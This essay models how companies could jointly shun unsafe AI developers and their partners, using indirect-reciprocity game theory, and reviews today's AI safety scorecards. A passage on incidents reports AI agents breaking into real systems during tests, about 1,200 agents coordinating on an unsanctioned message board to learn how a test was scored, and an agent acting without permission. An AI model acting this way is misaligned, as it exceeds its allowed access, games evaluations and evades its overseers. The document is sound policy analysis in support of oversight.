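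A participant earns *xV*, and a dealer earns *g* + (1 − *x*)*V*. Joining the scheme therefore pays only when

*x* > (1 + *g*/*V*)/2

If *V* is 30 million dollars a year and *g* is 10 million, as in the cloud provider's case, the threshold is two thirds.

| Share of companies that shun | A participant earns (millions) | A dealer earns (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 24 | 16 |
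| Two thirds | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 15 | 25 |
| Almost none | 0 | 40 |

When 80% of companies shun, a company that refused the developer but kept trading with everybody else would earn 30 million if the participants tolerated it, compared with 24 million for a participant. Companies would gradually switch to doing this, until nobody lost trade by dealing with the developer. The recursive rule is important because it removes this incentive: participants shun such a company too, and it earns only 6 million.

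The threshold rises with *g*. It is 50% for companies like the bank, which gain nothing directly from the developer. When *g* equals *V*, it reaches 100% and no amount of participation is enough, which agrees with the earlier condition for deterring a lone dealer.

There are two stable outcomes. If everyone shuns, a company that stops shunning has its income cut from 30 million to 10 million. If nobody shuns, a company that starts has its income cut from 40 million to nothing, because the strict rule requires it to refuse the entire market. Between these outcomes, participation tends to grow when it is above two thirds and to shrink when it is below. A scheme with full participation can therefore lose almost a third of its members and recover, but a new one has to recruit two thirds of the market before joining pays.

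### Breakaway blocs

Companies that leave together can fare differently from a lone dealer. If 20% of the market leaves, each of those companies earns 16 million outside but could earn about 24 million by going back, so they return. If 40% leaves, each leaver earns 22 million and each company still shunning earns 18 million. All of them earn less than when every company took part, but no leaver gains by returning alone, and the remaining companies gain by leaving too. Once all have left, each earns 40 million.

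So a bloc needs just over a third of the market and enough patience to get through the early losses. With more than two thirds, it would be better off immediately.

These figures assume that trade is spread evenly, which it isn't. A company's incentive to leave depends on how much of its own trade is inside the bloc. If the companies in one country do 70% of their business with each other, leaving together raises each one's income from 30 million to 31 million, even if the country makes up only a tenth of the world market. Sanctioned states that build rival payment systems are preparing for a similar joint exit.

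Basu describes an extreme case in which a kingdom's two provinces never trade with each other because their people want entirely different goods. Everyone in the inner province could end up paying the king while everyone in the outer province refuses. The outer province would look brave and the inner one servile, even if their people had the same attitude to the king. By the same reasoning, a country whose companies ignored a foreign safety rating might care about safety as much as any other country but have little trade to lose.

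Basu also suggests why breakaways may be rare. If trying to organise one counts as disloyalty, whoever makes the first approach risks being shunned before anyone has agreed to join. A safety scheme could adopt the same rule, but companies would then find it just as hard to organise against a bad norm.

### Getting to two thirds

A cautious company could start by refusing only the developer and trading with everyone else. This would cost it 10 million instead of 40 million, but it would put no pressure on companies that kept dealing with the developer. The scheme could therefore grow this way only among companies willing to lose money for safety.

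A conditional pledge would be safer. Companies would promise to shun the developer and its partners, but the promise would take effect only once two thirds of the market had signed. Scientific American describes a related model, published by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in 2010, in which members of a group punish cheats together when enough of them are willing. The burden on each punisher falls as more join in. The same is true of shunning, because each participant has fewer companies left to refuse.

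The pledge removes the danger of going first, but it doesn't make companies want the scheme. Each company earns 40 million from trade if nobody shuns and 30 million if everybody does. A company would sign if it thought a safer developer was worth more than 10 million a year to it, or if it expected the pledge to succeed anyway and didn't want to be left out.

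## Rating errors and disagreement between observers

A pledge like this works only if companies know who has kept it. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that they do. In practice, a rater will sometimes condemn a provider that refused to serve the unsafe developer, or clear one that served it. Companies may also disagree about whether the developer was unsafe.

### A rater that makes mistakes

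Suppose everyone follows one rater, and it gets each rating wrong with probability *μ*. The cloud provider can still earn 10 million dollars a year from the developer (*g*) and 30 million from everyone else (*V*). Under Stern Judging, the earlier condition for refusing then becomes

(1 − 2*μ*) × *V* > *g*

The error counts twice because it takes trade away from providers that refuse and gives trade back to providers that deal.

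| Error rate | Provider earns by refusing (millions) | Provider earns by dealing (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 2% | 29.4 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 27 | 13 |
| 20% | 24 | 16 |
| One third | 20 | 20 |

Deterrence fails once the rater is wrong a third of the time. In general, deterrence requires an error rate below (1 − *g*/*V*)/2, so the rater must be more accurate when the offer is larger. If the developer raises its offer to 28 million, the rater must err less than about 3% of the time to deter the provider from accepting.

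Observers can also misread what happened before anyone judges it. Glynatsi and colleagues allow for this with a second factor, the chance that observers recognise an offence. If observers mistake one deal in four for a refusal and the rater errs 10% of the time, the threat is worth 0.75 × 0.8 × 30, or 18 million. That would still deter our provider, but only narrowly if the developer could pay more.

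Rating errors also cost companies that obey the norm. A provider that never serves an unsafe developer still loses its 30 million whenever the rater makes an error. This costs it an average of 0.6 million a year at a 2% error rate and 3 million at 10%, even in years when every developer is careful.

People who distrust a reputation can sometimes rely on their own experience instead. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, by Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, finds that reputation can sustain cooperation with fewer repeat meetings than personal experience, but only if observers misread other people's acts with a probability below (1 − *c*/*b*)/2. This is the same as the provider's limit, with *c*/*b* in place of *g*/*V*. The bank can't rely on its own experience, because it learns about outages and invoices from its dealings with the cloud provider, but not whether the developer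 is safe.

### Penalising deals and penalising association

As noted earlier, the Shunning rule leaves only half of players in good standing, however small the error rate.

Let *h* be the share of players in good standing. Under Stern Judging, a player always has a right move, which is to help a partner in good standing and refuse one in bad standing. The right move earns a good rating unless the rater errs, which happens with probability *μ*. So *h* is 1 − *μ*, or 98% when *μ* is 2%.

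Under the Shunning rule, a player who meets someone good helps and gets a good rating with probability 1 − *μ*. A player who meets someone bad refuses, and then gets a good rating only by mistake, with probability *μ*. The share in good standing settles where

*h* = *h*(1 − *μ*) + (1 − *h*)*μ*

The only solution is one half, for any *μ* above zero. Apart from errors, each player's new rating matches that of whoever they last met, so errors accumulate over successive rounds. If everyone starts out good and raters err 2% of the time, 98% are in good standing after one round, 83% after ten and 56% after fifty. More accurate rating only slows this decline. With an error rate of 0.1%, the share in good standing falls to 75% after about 350 rounds.

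Rating errors therefore spread less under a scheme that penalises deals than under one that penalises any contact. A partner can protect its own rating under the first scheme by turning away a wrongly condemned company. Under the second, even refusing the deal doesn't protect the partner, and an auditor who visited a failing developer to see whether it had improved would also get a bad rating.

A scheme of the first kind could become one of the second kind without anyone intending it. The Chamar host who lost his caste over a midday meal couldn't have known that his guest was an outcaste, so for him a rule about dealing worked like a rule about contact. Companies would be in the same position if they couldn't find out who their partners were serving. To avoid this, they would need a published list of bad ratings and time to end existing contracts after a new name was added.

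Bad ratings are harder to contain in groups than in pairs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, study games in which several players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. Under the most robust norms, players in good standing contribute when all the others are good and withhold when exactly one of them is bad. Wei and colleagues found 128 such norms in three-player games. Under 12 of them, if too few players start in good standing, ratings deteriorate until almost everyone is bad, because a bad player among other bad players gets a bad rating whatever he does. In two-player games, by contrast, ratings recover from any starting point.

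A joint research programme or a shared data centre would resemble the group game. One failing member could halt the whole project, and the others would need a way to regain their standing that didn't depend on finding well-rated partners. Wei and colleagues also found that mistaken bad ratings harm cooperation much more than mistaken good ones.

### Getting back into good standing

Under Stern Judging, if the rater errs 2% of the time, a wrongly condemned provider has a 98% chance of recovering at its next rating by serving a good customer or turning down a bad one. Under the Shunning rule, its chance is one half because recovery depends on which customer it meets.

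It is less clear how the developer itself could regain good standing. In the donation game, a bad player does so by helping a good one. But an unsafe developer sells its models to reputable customers every day, and those sales are not evidence of its safety. The rater would have to say what the developer must fix and then assess it again.

In the largest comparison of norms so far, *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined 1,048,576 combinations of a strategy for acting and a norm for judging. They tested each combination across every kind of two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome overall. The combinations that kept cooperation both high and very stable all had a consistent norm, meaning one that gives a good rating to exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes. The most stable ones were also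 contrite, meaning that players in bad standing make amends by cooperating with anyone they meet.

This sort of contrition would backfire in the AI case, because a provider in bad standing could make amends by serving anyone who asked, including the unsafe developer. Under Stern Judging, which is consistent but not contrite, the provider would have to refuse the developer instead.

Another of their results is more favourable to secondary shunning. In stag hunts, games where each player does best by matching what the other does, people who cooperate with everyone can invade a population that follows any of the four leading-eight norms that don't penalise helping a bad player, such as Simple Standing. Trade is closer to a stag hunt than to a donation in that a company usually gains by dealing with a willing partner. The result agrees with the earlier conclusion that the norm needs a penalty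 on third parties once refusing costs money.

A rater could also forgive some offenders at random. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues study a rule like this, called Generous Scoring, which always gives a good rating to people who help and sometimes gives one to people who refuse. Random forgiveness limits the damage from mistakes, but it uses up the same margin that errors do. If a rater lets off a share *q* of the providers that deal with the developer, the condition for deterrence becomes

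(1 − *q*) × (1 − 2*μ*) × *V* > *g*

With a 10% error rate, the rater in our example could forgive up to 58% of them. It would do better to forgive providers that have ended the contract, because that policy doesn't benefit a provider that hopes to keep dealing.

Real people may be slower to forgive than Stern Judging requires. In an experiment described in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, observers rated donors on a five-point scale and changed their ratings gradually. They also judged a justified refusal partly by the donor's existing reputation. A provider with a poor record might therefore get little credit for dropping the developer, and so have less reason to do it.

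### Ratings that are missing or out of date

No rater could watch every contract. In Kim and Murase's model, missed observations do no harm, because penalties become rarer but last longer and the two effects cancel out. The model does show harm when ratings fade to "unknown", because some offenders escape penalties when unknown parties get the benefit of the doubt. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which uses a continuous scale instead of good and bad ratings, also finds that missed observations mainly affect how quickly the population settles.

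For the cloud provider, fading means that the threat shrinks in proportion to the share of customers who don't know its rating. With a 2% error rate, the threat works only if at least 35% of the provider's trade is with customers who know its rating.

The cancellation is less reassuring for real companies. In the model, a one in ten chance of being shunned for ten years is no different from being shunned for one year for certain. A company might survive one year without most of its customers but not ten. Its managers may also care much less about trade lost after they leave.

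Still, a rater with a small staff should probably leave old ratings in force until it has replaced them. Suppose half its ratings are fresh, with 2% wrong, and half are stale, with 20% wrong. The threat to our provider is worth 23.4 million on average if the rater keeps them all, and 14.4 million if it withdraws the stale ones. A stale rating adds to deterrence as long as it is right more often than wrong. But keeping the stale ratings also leaves a fifth of the blameless companies in that half with bad ratings, and AI developers change their products often enough for ratings to go stale quickly.

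### When each observer has its own opinion

All of this assumes that everyone shares the same rating, even when it is wrong. Without a common rater, people can follow the same rule and still reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob is a cheat, and Charlie thinks he is honest. Bob asks Alice for help and she refuses, as Stern Judging requires. Charlie sees her refuse someone he thinks is honest, so he rates her badly. If she had helped Bob, Charlie would have approved, but anyone who shared her opinion of Bob would have rated her badly. Later Alice asks Charlie for help, and he refuses. Everyone who still thinks well of Alice now thinks worse of Charlie. Everyone has followed the rule, but the disagreement about Bob has led to disagreements about Alice and Charlie too.

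Stern Judging is especially prone to this because changing the recipient's rating reverses the verdict on every act. Two observers who disagree about Bob will also disagree about Alice, unless one of them makes a mistake. Under Simple Standing, they disagree about her only if she refuses. Under Image Scoring, their opinions of Bob don't affect how they rate Alice.

Disagreement grows by much the same arithmetic as taint under the Shunning rule. If everyone watches every act and each observer independently errs 2% of the time, two observers who start in full agreement disagree on about 28% of people after ten rounds. Eventually they disagree on about half, as they would if each rated people by tossing a coin.

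Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight under these conditions. In their simulations of 90 players, a third followed one of the eight norms, a third always helped, and a third never helped. Each player saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. The followers of Stern Judging ended up giving everyone random ratings, so they couldn't tell defectors from fellow followers. This confirmed earlier studies that found the norm too unforgiving when opinions are private.

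They then let players copy whoever was doing well, with *b* at five times *c*. When Stern Judging competed with the two unconditional strategies, defectors took over almost the whole population. Simple Standing prevailed only 0.5% of the time, because defectors could earn good ratings by refusing to help one another. Only Consistent Standing, a contrite member of the eight, did well against both rivals, prevailing 89% of the time. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65% when they varied the stakes and the noise level.

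Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no norm can make it advantageous to help only people of good reputation if opinions are statistically independent, meaning that one person's view of Bob gives no clue to anyone else's. Alice's future depends on what Charlie thinks of her, and he judges her treatment of Bob by his own opinion of Bob. Since her opinion of Bob tells her nothing about Charlie's, he sees her helping and refusing more or less at random. The help she receives then rises or falls in a straight line with how often she helps, and so does her payoff. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so she gains nothing by choosing whom to help rather than helping everyone or nobody.

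The exception is when the line is flat, as under Generous Scoring. All actions then earn the same payoff, so nobody has an incentive either to abandon the norm or to keep it. The proof also leaves open whether a mixture of several strategies could sustain cooperation.

### How much disagreement a provider can tolerate

The same reasoning extends to the cloud provider. Suppose a share *s* of its other trade is with customers who consider the developer unsafe, and the rest is with customers who consider it safe. If both groups apply Stern Judging, the provider keeps *sV* by refusing and (1 − *s*)*V* + *g* by dealing. It should refuse only if

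*s* > (1 + *g*/*V*)/2

If *g* is 10 million and *V* is 30 million, *s* must exceed two thirds. When a third of customers disagree with the rating, the damage is the same as when the rater is wrong a third of the time.

That may be too pessimistic. Customers who think the developer is safe might be annoyed at a provider for dropping it, but most probably wouldn't leave. If none left, refusing would pay whenever *sV* exceeded *g*, and a third of the provider's trade would be enough. The true threshold is probably between one third and two thirds.

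The provider can also ask its largest customers what they think of the developer, which Alice cannot do in the proof. Real companies seldom form opinions independently, since they read the same news and talk to one another.

Watching the same acts keeps observers in agreement much better under some rules than others. Murase and Hilbe find that when everyone watches the same acts and errs 2% of the time, if one follower of Simple Standing has a good opinion of someone, another does too about 98% of the time. For Stern Judging the figure is only 50%, and cooperation is unstable however large the benefit. This is a serious problem for secondary shunning because, of the four main rules, only Stern Judging can make a provider give up a profitable deal.

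### Bringing opinions together

People can reach agreement by gossiping. In the model that Murase and Hilbe adapt, players meet at random and copy each other's opinions of third parties. With the Swiss stakes and a 2% error rate, their formulas imply that Stern Judging becomes stable once a second player shares a first player's good opinion at least 76% of the time. But at 76%, players would still refuse about a third of all requests. For nine in ten opinions to be favourable, that figure would have to be about 95%.

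Gossip makes opinions more alike, but not more accurate. If the first rumour about a developer is false, companies may agree on the wrong judgement sooner. Murase and Hilbe point out that agreement also gets harder to reach as groups grow. A dozen chip makers and cloud companies might reach agreement, but several thousand banks and hospital chains probably wouldn't.

Another remedy is for observers to take the perspective of the person they are judging. Charlie would ask whether Alice believed that Bob was a cheat, and would excuse her if she did. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, note that this can restore cooperation, but that it takes effort and invites deception. Someone who didn't want to help could pretend to have a low opinion of everybody. In the AI case, a provider that wanted to keep the developer's business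 would instead be tempted to say that it considered the developer safe, and its customers would have trouble proving that it didn't.

Finer ratings also help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replaced the two labels with a score, for instance from −5 to 5. Approved acts add a point, disapproved acts subtract one, and players help anyone whose score is zero or more. A single misread act therefore rarely changes how anyone behaves. Four of the leading eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts, and all eight became better at recognising defectors.

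But the buffer that protects a company from mistaken ratings also delays the penalty for real offences. A provider with the top score of 5 could serve an unsafe developer through five reviews and stay in good standing, losing its customers only after the sixth. With annual reviews, it could collect 60 million dollars before then. A supplier that made a single large shipment of processors might never lose its good standing. A graded scheme would have to deduct more points for serious offences, which would bring back some of the sensitivity to error.

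### How many judges, and how strict

The most direct remedy is a shared rater. Radzvilavicius and colleagues model a panel of judges much like Kessinger and Plotkin's, and vary its size and strictness. A very strict panel calls someone good only if all members approve, while a very tolerant one does so if any member approves. In simulations with 50 players, *b* five times *c*, and 2% error rates, the best panel always had more than one member, but two were usually enough. Strict panels worked best under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, and tolerant ones under Image Scoring and the Shunning rule, where a single meeting with a bad player can set off a cascade of refusals.

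A panel judging cloud providers should not necessarily be strict, even though it would use Stern Judging. Suppose two judges see the same evidence and each independently errs 2% of the time. Under a strict rule, where both must approve, they wrongly condemn about 4% of the providers that refused the developer and almost never clear one that dealt with it. Under a tolerant rule, where one approval is enough, they almost never condemn a provider that refused, but they clear about 4% of those that dealt with the developer. Both rules deter deals equally, since a deal raises a provider's expected loss by 28.8 million dollars under either one. But errors cost a provider that obeys the norm about 1.2 million dollars a year under the strict rule and only 12,000 dollars under the tolerant one.

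Strictness has a clearer advantage when judges look at different interactions. If a provider has ten contracts, one of them with the developer, and each of two judges inspects one contract at random, the strict panel catches the provider 19% of the time and the tolerant panel 1%. This probably explains much of the difference, since judges in these models may see different interactions. A panel that relies on spot checks should therefore be strict, while one that can see all of a provider's large contracts could be tolerant.

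More judges could also make a scheme work when its raters are poor. If three judges are each wrong a third of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong only about 26% of the time. The threat to our provider would then be worth 14.4 million, enough to make it refuse the 10 million. But if all three rely on the developer's own safety report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the extra judges will help very little.

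Companies would also have to follow the panel when they disagreed with it. Radzvilavicius and colleagues find that this habit can spread by imitation, because people who use the shared rating avoid damaging disagreements and so do better than those who rely on their own judgment. The bank would have a similar incentive, since if its business partners all followed the panel's rating, it would lose trade by acting on a private belief that the cloud provider had done nothing wrong. This incentive keeps the scheme stable, but it also leads companies to enforce a mistaken rating that many of them privately doubt.

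A second rater could undo much of this if it had a large following and gave the developer a different grade. Suppose half of the provider's trade is with customers who follow the first rater and half is with customers who follow the second, and both groups enforce their ratings strictly. The provider then loses 15 million whether it deals with the developer or refuses, so it does better to deal and collect the developer's 10 million. A larger *V* wouldn't help, because it would raise both losses equally.

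## How AI developers are rated today

Several organisations already grade AI developers on safety. They didn't design their grades for a shunning scheme, but a new rater would have to use much the same evidence, so it would probably face the same problems.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a new edition about twice a year. The latest, from July 2026, covers nine companies. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published. The institute also sent each company a survey, and five answered.

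Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as zero. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

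No company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. xAI scored 0.65, just short of the 0.7 where a D- seems to start, and a grade one notch higher in a single domain would have lifted it to about that boundary. This hardly matters in a ranking, but if an F triggered secondary shunning, that one notch would determine whether every company that deals with xAI counted as an offender.

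### SaferAI and the other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates developers more narrowly, on their safety frameworks. Many developers have published such a framework, which sets out the dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion run from 0% to 100%, and vague wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a firm commitment.

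Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%. These scores cover frameworks in force in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026.

The table sets the scores beside the latest Index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition.

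| Developer | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No framework |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% |
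| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No framework |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | No framework |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies only on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

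Other raters test the models themselves. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on safety, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on most capabilities but trailed on safety. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* rates OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as consistently low risk, and finds a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) describes a tracker that looks at models working as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between them, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst.

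### How far the scorecards agree

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second on both the Index and SaferAI's list, and xAI ranks last of the five developers that appear on both. The order of those five differs only for Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one percentage point apart at SaferAI. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the difference arises because they score only written commitments, and Meta's are more explicit about how a disaster might unfold, while the other raters also count things like safety research.

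Across those five developers, the July Index and SaferAI's scores have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Five companies are too few for this to mean much, and the two ratings aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the domain that covers frameworks. Even in that domain, the institute's panel rated DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-).

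Corporate sustainability ratings have been around longer than ratings of AI developers, but the agencies that produce them still disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The average correlation between two agencies was 0.54, and pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings is about 0.99. Credit ratings are easier to check because borrowers eventually repay or default.

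If two raters in a shunning scheme each failed the lower half of companies, and their scores followed a normal distribution, they would disagree on about 32% of companies at a correlation of 0.54, about 16% at 0.87, and about 5% at 0.99. When two raters with equal followings disagree about a developer, the cloud provider in the earlier example does better to keep its contract.

Agreeing on a common list of topics probably wouldn't fix this. Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same topic differently, 38% to their covering different topics, and only 6% to their weighting topics differently. Two AI raters might agree that outside testing matters, for example, but one might count the tests while the other might check whether the testers could publish what they found.

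### Safety or disclosure

The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Its grades show the difficulty. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got an F for risk assessment, which relies heavily on what developers publish about their testing, but a C- for current harms, where outsiders' tests of their models count for a lot. Meta scored higher than both companies on risk assessment, with a D+, but lower on current harms, with a D-.

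Most Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study in which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had published model-specific safety results, and only nine had them by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. The companies may have run tests privately, and Chinese regulators require security assessments that don't have to be public.

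A rater that treats silence as failure would fail about 95% of these releases, including any safe ones. But giving every silent developer the benefit of the doubt, which seemed best in Kim and Murase's model, would give developers a reason to stay silent. The benefit of the doubt makes more sense for a company that nobody has examined yet than for one that has refused to be examined.

Disclosure also takes effort. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies that prepare their own transparency reports and engage more with the raters score considerably higher. A small, careful developer could therefore score lower than a large, careless one that has a compliance department.

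A low grade can reflect reported harms as well as a failure to answer the institute's survey. xAI skipped the survey for the first time this year, and its grade for information sharing, which partly depends on answering it, fell from C to D. Its F for current harms reflects reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images, including some of minors.

Published promises may not be reliable either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing those results. An early draft of that framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity, and xAI removed them from the final version. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers also found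 that the four top-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Published results are useful because other people can check them. But when a grade combines disclosure and safety, a cloud provider can't tell from a low grade whether its customer is dangerous or merely secretive.

### The price of admitting an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Over the following weeks, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted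 evidence that their surroundings were real.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

Their openness may not have caused the trouble. Authorities have good reason to investigate something as serious as a break-in, and the victim may notice it even if the developer keeps quiet. But a developer whose agents had a smaller accident that nobody outside had seen might take what happened here as a reason not to announce it.

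A shunning scheme could make this much worse. A developer will weigh the business it loses by reporting an accident against the business it would lose if somebody else exposed it, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If reporting would cost it $10 million and exposure would cost $40 million, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 25%. If the rater penalises reported and exposed accidents equally, the developer gains by hiding an accident whenever there is any chance that it won't be exposed.

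So the rater has to punish concealment much more than the accident itself. Full shunning makes this hard, because a developer that loses all its business partners after an honest report has nothing more to lose by hiding the next accident.

The Index already partly rewards honesty. One indicator credits companies for reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies, and another covers a company's response to an incident as well as the harm. Reviewers credited Alibaba for how it handled a case in which an AI agent acted without permission. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the panel will first judge the summer's break-ins in the next edition. Marking Anthropic and OpenAI down relative to developers that reported nothing would punish honesty, unless the panel had grounds to think the others had nothing to report.

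Governments can also make reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the example above, a fine of that size would lower the necessary chance of exposure only from 25% to about 24%. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which could matter far more to a large developer. But a legal duty still does little to get accidents reported when nobody else can detect them.

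Outside investigators make exposure more likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the OpenAI incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A rater working from public documents could hardly have found this out. The report also made it possible to judge the incident by what the agents had done, not only by OpenAI's admission.

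### Evaluators' access

An investigator can read internal records only if the developer provides them or a law requires it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, and other companies said little about whether their testers were free to publish. OpenAI also told the institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Outside testers would have missed a danger that arose during that period.

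Outside evaluators' access may be improving. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the field's science and independence. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April has sections on how external reviewers are selected and on when and how much access they get.

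Evaluators also rely on employees who will explain what the records mean. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

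The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. Developers have secrets worth protecting, including security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and a company can't let every employee decide alone what to pass on. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn, because employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably tell METR less in future. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with evaluators in advance on what staff may discuss, and a rater could give credit for such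 agreements.

### No penalty for the partners

None of these scorecards has consequences for anyone who deals with a low scorer. The Future of Life Institute hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", but it aims that pressure at the developers. A cloud provider that signs a contract with xAI or Mistral gets no grade for doing so, which is similar to its position under Simple Standing.

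eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises corporate buyers to ask developers for current test results, incident procedures and explanations of any change in their safety commitments. It doesn't tell them to avoid the three that failed, and it warns against reading the grades as a simple list of safe and unsafe suppliers.

Somebody would have to choose a pass mark to turn the grades into such a list before companies could enforce it. If the pass mark on the Index were a B, all nine developers would fail, and a customer who left one would have no approved rival to go to. SaferAI also rates some of the industry's main suppliers. Nvidia, whose chips most developers depend on, scored 16%, the same as xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud services, scored 18%. If a pass mark on SaferAI's scores were high enough to fail xAI, Nvidia would fail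 too, and under secondary shunning everyone who bought Nvidia's chips would become an offender.

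## Paying the rater, bribery and hidden dealing

A rater needs funding to gather evidence on every developer and, under secondary shunning, to find out who still trades with the failing ones. The system also has to stop the companies being rated from paying the rater more than its funders do, because a supplier as large as Nvidia could lose a lot of money if a rating cut it off from its customers.

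### A rating that anyone can read for free

The bank can use a safety rating without paying for it. Once the rater publishes the developer's grade, the bank can read it in the newspaper. It might even shun everyone the rater condemns while leaving others to pay for the ratings.

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) shows how free-riding can destroy a rating system that its users fund. Some players in the model pay *k* towards the system, help people in good standing and refuse the rest. Others behave the same way but don't pay. Both types earn the same reputation and get the same help, so those who don't pay are always better off by *k*, under any assessment rule and however small *k* is. The payers gradually disappear, the rating system runs out of money, and cooperation collapses.

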